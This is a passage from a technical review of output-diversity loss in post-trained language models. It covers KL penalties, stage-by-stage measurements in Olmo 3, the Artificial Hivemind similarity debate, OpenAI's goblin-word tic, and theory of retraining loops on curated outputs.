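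The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. Setting β to 1 would make the model's answers match an 80/20 vote if the reference model had no preference of its own, but the exponent for typicality would still be greater than 1. If annotators had no typicality bias, that exponent would fall to 1, but at β = 0.1 a 60% majority would still become 98% of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that these mechanisms persist as preference datasets grow, because they come from the population of annotators and not from a shortage of data.

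Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to this narrowing. Slocum and colleagues identify it as the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising the average score and treats the penalty as counteracting it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero, so an answer could still appear only once in a million samples.

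Splitting the penalty into its two parts resolves much of this disagreement. The negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, a measure of variety, plus the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. Without any penalty, a policy that always gave the single highest-scoring answer would be optimal, so the penalty does protect variety. But one coefficient, β, controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let the policy move away from the reference model's flaws also weakens the incentive for variety.

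Researchers also disagree about imperfect training. The derivation uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), which is large when the policy often gives answers that are improbable under π* but can stay small when the policy omits some probable ones. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the lost variety to this asymmetry. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using other divergences, a remedy they consider neglected.

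GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the asymmetry matters only if the policy is too inflexible to match π*. A flexible policy can match π* under either kind of divergence, but it will still lack variety if π* does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the inflexible case, with scores that mark answers only as valid or invalid. As β shrinks, any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs resemblance to the reference model, so training tends towards policies that repeat a few safe answers. The same chatbot could have both problems, with a narrow π* and a policy that misses parts of it.

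### Which stage of training loses the variety

All of this theory concerns training on scores or preferences. Before that stage, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the intermediate versions.

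The study compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics and story writing. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. An embedding model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average distance between the answers was used as the measure of variety. The "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, while the "Instruct" models answer directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

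| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came before preference training began, so neither typicality bias nor majority amplification can explain it directly. Karouzos and colleagues point to the fine-tuning examples, about 2.3 million answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers made Instruct by training the fine-tuned Think model further on examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. This recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, but preference training then removed much of it again.

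Preference training may still have contributed indirectly to the early loss, because finished chatbots wrote the examples. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the two sets of examples differed in more than their number of sources, and Instruct started from a model whose answers had already narrowed.

The Tulu 3 models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of the models' poems on a percentage scale. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after direct preference optimisation. Preference training cut the remaining variety by about half, but supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop.

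In Olmo 3, the final stage rewarded answers that a program could check and had no KL penalty. Average variety still changed little, probably because training stopped long before it reached the best policy for its scores. The exception was school mathematics, where Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning as it concentrated on one dominant way to solve the problems. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the other stages, preserved 93% of the variety on average. But a language-model judge preferred the resulting models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

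The model's answers lost variety more in meaning than in wording. In stories, the average distance in meaning between Think's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so looking only at wording would have suggested that the model had become more varied.

Some of the loss was also welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among correct answers alone. 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

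The base model is therefore a questionable standard for how varied a chatbot should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead compares a model's outputs with a target distribution. By this standard, outputs can be too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case. So a drop in variety after training is not always a fault, and fine-tuning does not inevitably narrow a model's answers.

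### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The user can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

The reasoning is that the most probable reply depends on the prompt. If a model has collapsed completely, a request for one joke always returns the most probable joke. A request for five returns the most probable list of five, which at least contains different jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most probable reply may be a fair description of what the model learned before preference training. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, and its average over ten trials was close to how often the states' names appear in RedPajama,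 a public collection of training text (KL divergence of 0.12).

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of ordinary prompts across poems, stories and jokes. On the poem task with the final stages of Tulu 3, it kept the variety score at around 30, compared with about 11 for ordinary prompts. Larger models gained more, and smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers when they had to produce several at once in a fixed format.

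Asking for probabilities may contribute less than asking for a list. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, so the list accounted for nearly all the improvement. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities accounted for a larger share.

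*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions with verbalized sampling, which asks the model to give each answer a probability. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. These results give little reason to prefer verbalized sampling when the aim is to list all the valid answers.

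Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own. They base this on a different test, in which suppressing Think's written reasoning lowered accuracy on hard problems but left variety unchanged. Verbalized sampling shows that a narrowed model can still produce many of the answers it no longer gives by default, but a user has to know to ask for them.

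### Training for variety

Developers can also change the training so that the model's answers stay varied without a special prompt. Diverse preference optimisation (Lanchantin and colleagues) does this by changing which pairs of answers the model learns from.

The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. In the usual procedure, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues form two groups instead. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the developer sets a threshold of 20%, answers that score at least 8 form the good group and answers that score at most 2 form the bad group. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the bad group the rejected one. Ordinary direct preference optimisation on these pairs then raises the probability of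 rare, good answers and lowers that of common, bad ones. With a threshold of zero, the method matches the usual procedure.

The developer has to decide what counts as unusual. Lanchantin and colleagues tried using the probability the model assigns to an answer, how often its words appear in the other answers, and another language model's judgment.

In the experiment on generating random people, the method produced up to 30% more different names, cities and occupations than the original Llama model, and up to 45.6% more than ordinary preference training. Quality was also higher than with ordinary preference training. On story writing, the researchers report 74.6% more variety at similar win rates.

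These results show no measurable loss of quality, but the test with random people was easy. Every answer in the correct format had the same score, so the researchers did not have to separate good answers from bad ones, and preferring rare answers did not lower quality. The measure of quality also came from a reward model, ArmoRM. If ArmoRM shares people's typicality bias, it underrated the unusual answers, and the method worked better than the results suggest.

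GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the scores instead of the pairs. They raise the score of each good answer just enough to offset its lower probability in the reference model. At β = 0.1, they add 0, 0.05 and 0.09 to the scores of the three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best policy then gives all three the same probability. They report gains in quality and variety for language models and for models that design molecules.

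Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to the reference model, and weight them separately. If the weight on variety is w times the other weight, the best policy is the usual one with each whole answer's probability raised to the power 1/w and rescaled. With w = 3, the narrowed probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The order of the answers does not change, so the best one remains the most probable. Raising the temperature, the more common technique, flattens the probabilities at every token, and errors build up over a long answer. In one of their examples, a story generated at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of computer code.

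Quality still fell when the weight on variety became large. The drop was clearest in mathematics, where the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to 128 attempts at each problem. On the hardest school problems, the more varied model solved 10% more than the ordinary one when both used all 128 attempts. The ordinary model did best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models also did worse with only one attempt. A company whose users read only the first answer therefore has a reason to prefer the narrower model.

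## Whether models from different companies answer alike

Each company's model can give a narrower range of answers without resembling the others, so researchers have to give many models the same prompts to see whether they answer alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* and concluded that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed part of their data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and argued that the published evidence does not establish that conclusion.

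### How the study measured similarity

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept short, harmless queries in English. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of these as open-ended, meaning they have many possible good answers, and the other 8,817 as not open-ended. One open-ended query was "Give me a tip for managing a team of coworkers." Three people checked each of 100 open-ended queries, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 89.

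The researchers picked 100 queries and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Their main analysis covers 25 of these models. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and left out the least probable tokens at each step. In a second setting, meant to produce more variety, they raised the temperature to 2 and used a different rule, min-p, to exclude improbable tokens.

The researchers measured similarity by using an OpenAI model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers have nothing in common.

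When one model answered the same query several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p sampling, 81% of pairs of these answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models, rather than the single model expected if each had its own way of answering.

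### One metaphor or two

The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having a language model record what each answer compares time to. They used 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and 750 new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

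| Time compared to | Original answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

An answer with several metaphors counts once for each, so the shares overlap. Among answers with only one metaphor, 92.0% used the river in the original set and 85.1% did in the new one.

The description of two clusters was wrong, but the correction makes this example look more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise the many rarer metaphors because their presence means a different prompt might bring them out. In the new answers, though, 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in lists, which a few models gave even though the prompt asked for only one metaphor.

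The team also ran algorithms that count clusters in the embeddings. They found from 4 to 44 clusters in the original answers, though two of the algorithms found two clusters at coarser settings. The labels are better evidence because anyone can check them against the text.

Time supports the Hivemind claim better than most topics do. The researchers had the same 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics and sampled 100 answers on each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food or hope. For the median topic, it accounted for about a third.

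### Similar compared with what

Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of 0.8 with the similarity between answers to different queries, which has a median of about 0.11. But two answers to the same query share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they would score above 0.11 even if they had no ideas in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When a language model labelled the ideas, the median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8. When they grouped answers by their embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. The original study's 61.2% is still two to three times these shares, so the stricter baseline accounts for only part of the effect.

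However, the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so the remaining effect is evidence that a model's own answers narrow, not that different companies' models converge. The stricter baseline also leaves out every pair that shares an idea, so answers from a group of people would exceed it too, because some of them would think of the same thing.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so they might often choose that metaphor too if asked for one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

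The finding that the 50 most similar answers come from about eight models concerns different models, but it has no baseline. If the 25 models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would miss any given model about one time in eight, so they would include about 22 of the models. Eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing, and nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent writers. The count is also of models rather than companies, so the eight models may come from fewer than eight companies.

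Schaeffer and colleagues also report figures that allow a more direct comparison. Across the 12 topics, two metaphors by the same model had an average similarity of 0.81. The average for two different models (sometimes from the same company) is about 0.65, calculated from the spread of all the answers together. That is lower than even the stricter baseline, although the baseline comes from other prompts and models.

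Most of the models compared time to a river, yet the average embedding similarity between different models' metaphors was only 0.69, which makes the models look fairly distinct. Embeddings respond to length and phrasing as well as ideas, so models with different writing habits can get a low similarity score even when they make the same comparison. In the researchers' test, a pair of answers that shared an idea scored higher than a pair that did not in only 73% of cases.

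Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the Hivemind is real and do not claim that the models are varied. Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their study in October 2026, after this critique. They still describe a river and a weaver, but they acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation and that the study does not establish what causes the similarity.

### How scorers rate equally good answers

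The re-evaluation did not test the other half of *Artificial Hivemind*, which concerns models that score answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 queries and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They then scored the same 750 answers with six reward models and with two language-model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each given two sets of instructions.

The scorers' rankings only loosely followed the average human rating. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges.

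Jiang and colleagues then removed the answers with unusually high or low human ratings, which left 598 of similar quality. The reward models' average correlation fell to 0.21, and GPT-4o's correlation when judging overall quality fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Jiang and colleagues conclude that scorers are less reliable when the answers are about equally good.

Much of this drop would occur with any scorer. Removing the best and worst answers shrinks the differences a scorer has to detect, while its errors stay the same size. If human ratings follow a normal distribution, cutting off the top and bottom tenth reduces a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.23 without any change in the scorer's accuracy.

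The researchers also looked at answers that divided the raters, and the result depended on how they measured disagreement. For the 60 answers with the most evenly spread ratings, the correlation between the reward models' scores and human ratings was 0.18. For the 60 with the largest share of raters outside the majority, it was 0.32, almost the same as for the full set. With only 60 answers, chance alone could easily shift a correlation by 0.13. The study therefore gives good evidence that the reward models track human ratings poorly in general, and weaker evidence that they do worse when raters disagree.

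A reward model that tracks human ratings poorly is enough to narrow a model's answers, because training with a small KL penalty amplifies even slight differences in score between equally good answers. For rival companies' models to converge, their reward models would also have to prefer the same answers. Correlations with human ratings do not show whether they do, because two reward models can each correlate at 0.33 with those ratings and make quite different mistakes.

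There is some evidence that judges from different companies have different biases. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain what makes various kinds of merchants risky for a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations on a ten-point scale. The table compares the score each model gave its own work with the average it received from the other four.

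| Judge | Own score minus the others' average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 |

Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced these differences by about a quarter, but none changed sign. The judges also shared a bias, since their scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payment experts.

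A judge that scores every model leniently would also get a positive figure in the table, so the figures mix leniency with self-preference. Leniency adds the same amount to every score and leaves the winner unchanged, but a judge that favours one style gives producers a reason to adopt it. If Gemini and GPT favour different styles, producers who write for one will diverge in style from those who write for the other. The Visa Research study can only suggest this, because it covers one narrow task and uses a single set of explanations per model.

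### Where similarity between models could come from

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so the models may tend to give the same answers even before preference training. Some models also learn directly from other developers' models, as Olmo 3's Think models did. Companies may collect preferences from similar annotators with similar instructions, and typicality bias would lead all of them to reward familiar text. The prompt may also have an obvious answer that people would choose too.

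These causes can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose that two companies' base models both use the river for 40% of metaphors about time and six other images for 10% each. If each model gives one answer, the two will use the same image 22% of the time. Now suppose that each company, without seeing the other's data, does preference training that raises these probabilities to the third power and rescales them, as typicality bias can do. Both models then use the river 91% of the time, and their answers match 84% of the time.

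If one base model had favoured the river and the other the thief, the same training would have reduced the matches from 13% to 3%. Narrowing makes models more alike only when they already favour the same answers, so crediting a fixed share of the similarity to pretraining and the rest to preference training would be misleading.

To test how much a prompt's wording affects the similarity of answers, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 queries and gave them all to 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and answers to different wordings had an average of 0.78, so the exact wording matters little. But the paraphrases of each query had the same meaning, and the answers may be similar because the query has an obvious answer.

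Schaeffer and colleagues changed the request more substantially, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With the strongest of these prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that their language model could classify. The share it could not classify roughly doubled, so some of the new answers may have been vague rather than original. The models' typical answers were about a quarter further apart by one measure and no further apart by another. Prompts like these seem to make each model's own answers more varied more reliably than they make models differ from each other.

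Researchers could isolate the effect of pretraining by comparing base models from different companies, then repeating the comparison after each later stage of training. If the base models already favour the same answers, shared pretraining text is the likely source. Jiang and colleagues say they plan to extend their tests to base models. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the variety of Olmo 3's answers through these stages, but only within that one family of models.

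Separating the later causes would require controlled training. A researcher could train all four combinations of two base models and two sets of preference data from different companies. If models trained on the same preference data end up alike whichever base model they started from, the preference data is responsible for the similarity. Replacing the preference data with answers from two teacher models would test the effect of learning from other models' outputs.

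Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor its re-evaluation includes such an experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies all came to produce lists more often, but they can't answer the question either, because they started from the same model and their reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

### When similar answers are a fault

Similar answers are often correct. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight types according to which differences between answers a user would find meaningful.

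| Example request | Useful differences between answers |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct country |
| Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | Which number |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, not the result |
| Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | The approach |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Which facts to emphasise |
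| Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Views and suggestions |

The classification also affects how well similarity between answers can be measured. In a small test with 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers, 11 people marked each pair as the same or meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority's verdicts at 0.78 overall, but at only 0.43 for questions with a single correct answer. Language-model judges given the differences that counted for each type of request reached 0.90 to 0.94.

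Jain and colleagues studied repetition within one model, but their distinctions also apply to models from different companies. The open-ended queries in *Artificial Hivemind* include a request to explain the uses of biofuels in two or three sentences. Two models that list the same main uses have both fulfilled the request. An average over all queries combines this agreement with the repeated use of the river metaphor.

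The models' answers vary little even when more answers are possible, which is a better sign of trouble. Jiang and colleagues split the queries by whether at least one of three annotators saw more than 20 reasonable answers. Average similarity was 0.80 for the queries where one did and 0.84 for the rest. The small gap is suggestive, but the annotators often disagreed widely about the same query, which would blur any real difference between the groups.

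Judging a model's die rolls doesn't require a human baseline, because two fair rolls match one time in six. If two companies' models match much more often than that, at least one of them is not rolling fairly. There is no correct match rate for metaphors, and how much agreement is too much depends on the use. Someone who wants a line for a birthday card loses little if other people get the same one, but job applicants competing for one post have more reason to mind getting the same text.

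When people want advice or facts, they may ask a second chatbot to check the first. If both give the same wrong date or dosage, the user will probably take their agreement as confirmation. This is worse than getting the same gift recommendation twice, which only leaves the user with nothing new.

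## The goblin habit in ChatGPT and retraining on selected outputs

Developers often train a new model partly on answers that earlier models wrote. If a scorer favoured some of those answers, the features that raised their scores can pass to the next model and grow stronger with each generation. In April 2026, OpenAI described this happening with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

### How the habit grew

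*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute frequencies, so both words may still have been rare.

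The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later. Many of the goblins appeared in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its instructions told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

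Playful instructions could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at its reinforcement learning, using Codex, its coding tool, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI does not report how much higher, or how many datasets it checked.

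Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some topics produce both more mentions of goblins and higher scores. But an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word.

During training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them, although OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when those instructions were present. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible, but another reward that slightly favoured creature words everywhere would produce the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

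Answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and this reuse could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

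There is some outside evidence of the habit. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, also saw more creature words from GPT-5.5, with no instruction to suppress them. The only evidence for the cause, however, is OpenAI's own account. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts that the company published it after users had found the Codex instruction and started discussing it.

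The account also omits how OpenAI built the reward. OpenAI may have used a reward model fitted to people's choices, or a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. Only in the first case would the goblin habit trace back to recorded human preferences.

### How selection builds up over many rounds

Two years before OpenAI's report, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models keep learning from selected outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had image generators in mind. The JourneyDB dataset, for example, contains pictures that Midjourney users picked from sets of four, so a new model trained on it learns from people's selections.

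In their model, the current generator produces K candidates in each round and a person picks one. The chance of picking candidate x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates, where r is the reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The next generator learns to imitate the picks. If it learns perfectly, its outputs have the same distribution as the picks.

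When K is large, the sum over the candidates is close to K times the average of exp(r). Each candidate x then has a chance of about exp(r(x)) / (K × average) of becoming the pick. Since there are K candidates, the factor K cancels, which leaves

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

Repeating this for t rounds multiplies the starting probability by exp(t × r(x)), apart from rescaling. This gives the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking therefore have the same effect as ideal RLHF with β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds match β = 0.01, although nobody has fitted a reward model or set a penalty.

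Suppose a generator has three equally likely outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Their shares change as follows:

| Rounds | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.0001% |

The first two outputs would split a direct vote almost evenly. After one round the difference between their shares is hard to notice, and after 50 rounds the second output has almost disappeared.

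The process is slower with fewer candidates, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, the number of candidates. Small differences in reward grow at about (K − 1)/K of the speed in the table, which is half the speed with two candidates and three-quarters with four.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with two or more candidates, the generator converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. They assume that choices follow the formula with a fixed reward, and that each generator trains only on the picks and reproduces them exactly. The reward must also have a maximum, and the starting generator must have a nonzero probability of producing outputs that reach it.

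The proof rests on a simple inequality. In every round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / highest value of exp(r)

As long as the outputs differ in reward, the variance is positive and the average reward must rise. The average can't exceed the highest reward, so the variance must shrink to zero.

The theorem describes the narrowing of one generator, but it also implies that two companies' models will end up with the same output if they go through such a loop with a shared reward and a single output has the highest reward. For example, a second generator that starts with 1% on each of the first two outputs and 98% on the third also gives the first output over 99% after 50 rounds with the same reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, each model keeps its own starting proportions among them, so the models can remain different.

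Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. In each round, a generator made 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes after ten rounds.

In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward did not single out any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes grew steadily more uneven. A reward for playful answers could have spread creature words in the same way, even if nobody intended to encourage them.

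### What mixing in real data changes

Few developers train only on selected outputs. If a fixed share α of the training data in each round comes from another source, such as human writing, that source keeps putting back what selection removes. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive where the loop ends when the number of candidates is large:

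final probability of x = real-data probability of x × α / (1 − (1 − α) × exp(r(x))/c)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the three outputs above, with equal shares in the real data, the formula gives these final shares:

| Real data in each round | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 68.2% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
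| 50% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 25.7% |

Even 1% real data prevents complete collapse, but the top output still gets nearly all the probability. With 50% real data, the retraining loop still raises the average reward, and no output comes close to disappearing.

Real data also makes the result less sensitive to the exact reward. Zhao and colleagues show that without it, a small change in the reward can completely change the limit. If the second output's reward rose from 0.9 to 1.01, it would take over from the first. With half the data real, the same change would leave the two outputs with nearly equal shares.

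The guarantees are weaker when there are few candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each round's training data, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the share must be below a quarter, and at a share of 10% no output can become more than 1.5 times as probable as in the real data. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a single distribution under the same condition. It is an open question whether the loop always settles when the share is larger, but a larger share need not cause problems. In the test with the classifier's confidence, selected images made up a third of the data, and the ten classes stayed about equally common while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

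All these results assume that the real data stay the same. A developer who collects fresh text or images from the web each time may also collect selected outputs. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found generated images in LAION-5B, a large web collection used to train image models. If a habit is already common in the supposedly real data, adding more of those data will preserve it.

### When the people who choose want different things

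The theorem assumes that everyone has the same reward, but people who use chatbots and image generators have different preferences. Whether these differences preserve variety depends on their form.

Zhao and colleagues add a random amount to each candidate's reward to represent differences between people and changes in one person's mood. The loop still narrows to the outputs with the highest average exp(reward). The random amounts are independent across candidates, so nobody in the model has a consistent taste that affects all the candidates in a choice.

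Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, model two groups with consistent tastes. In each choice, a member of the first group picks with probability q, and a member of the second group otherwise. With many candidates, one round multiplies the probability of x by

q × exp(r₁(x)) / average of exp(r₁) + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x)) / average of exp(r₂)

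Using a separate average for each group preserves variety. Suppose the first group likes output A and the second likes output B. If A makes up nearly all the outputs, the first group's average is almost as high as its rating of A, so its picks hardly raise A's share. The second group's average is then low, so the few remaining examples of B receive a large multiplier, and B recovers because the second group chooses it whenever it appears.

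Falahati and colleagues prove that, if the two groups' favourites are far enough apart, the generator keeps producing both, and their final shares approach q and 1 − q as the distance grows. They describe this outcome as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's weight. For a mixture of two favourites, this gives each favourite a share equal to its group's weight.

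A calculation with two outputs shows how far apart the favourites have to be. Suppose 70% of choices come from people who like A and 30% from people who like B, and both groups rate their favourite higher by the same amount.

| Gap in reward | How often people pick their favourite from a pair | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

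B survives only if people pick their own group's favourite from a pair more than 70% of the time, which is the majority's share of the choices. A mild minority preference therefore disappears, as it would with a single shared reward.

The number of candidates matters even more. The proofs assume it is large, but chatbots usually offer two replies. With two candidates and equally strong tastes, the majority's favourite wins most of the pairs in which both outputs appear, so its share rises until the other output is gone. Having more candidates helps a rare output survive because it is more likely to be among them. If B makes up a tiny fraction b of the outputs, it appears among K candidates with probability about K × b. If a 30% minority always picks B when it can, B's new share is about 0.3 × K × b, which is larger than b only if K is at least 4. With Midjourney's four pictures, a group needs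 to make more than a quarter of the choices to keep its favourite from disappearing.

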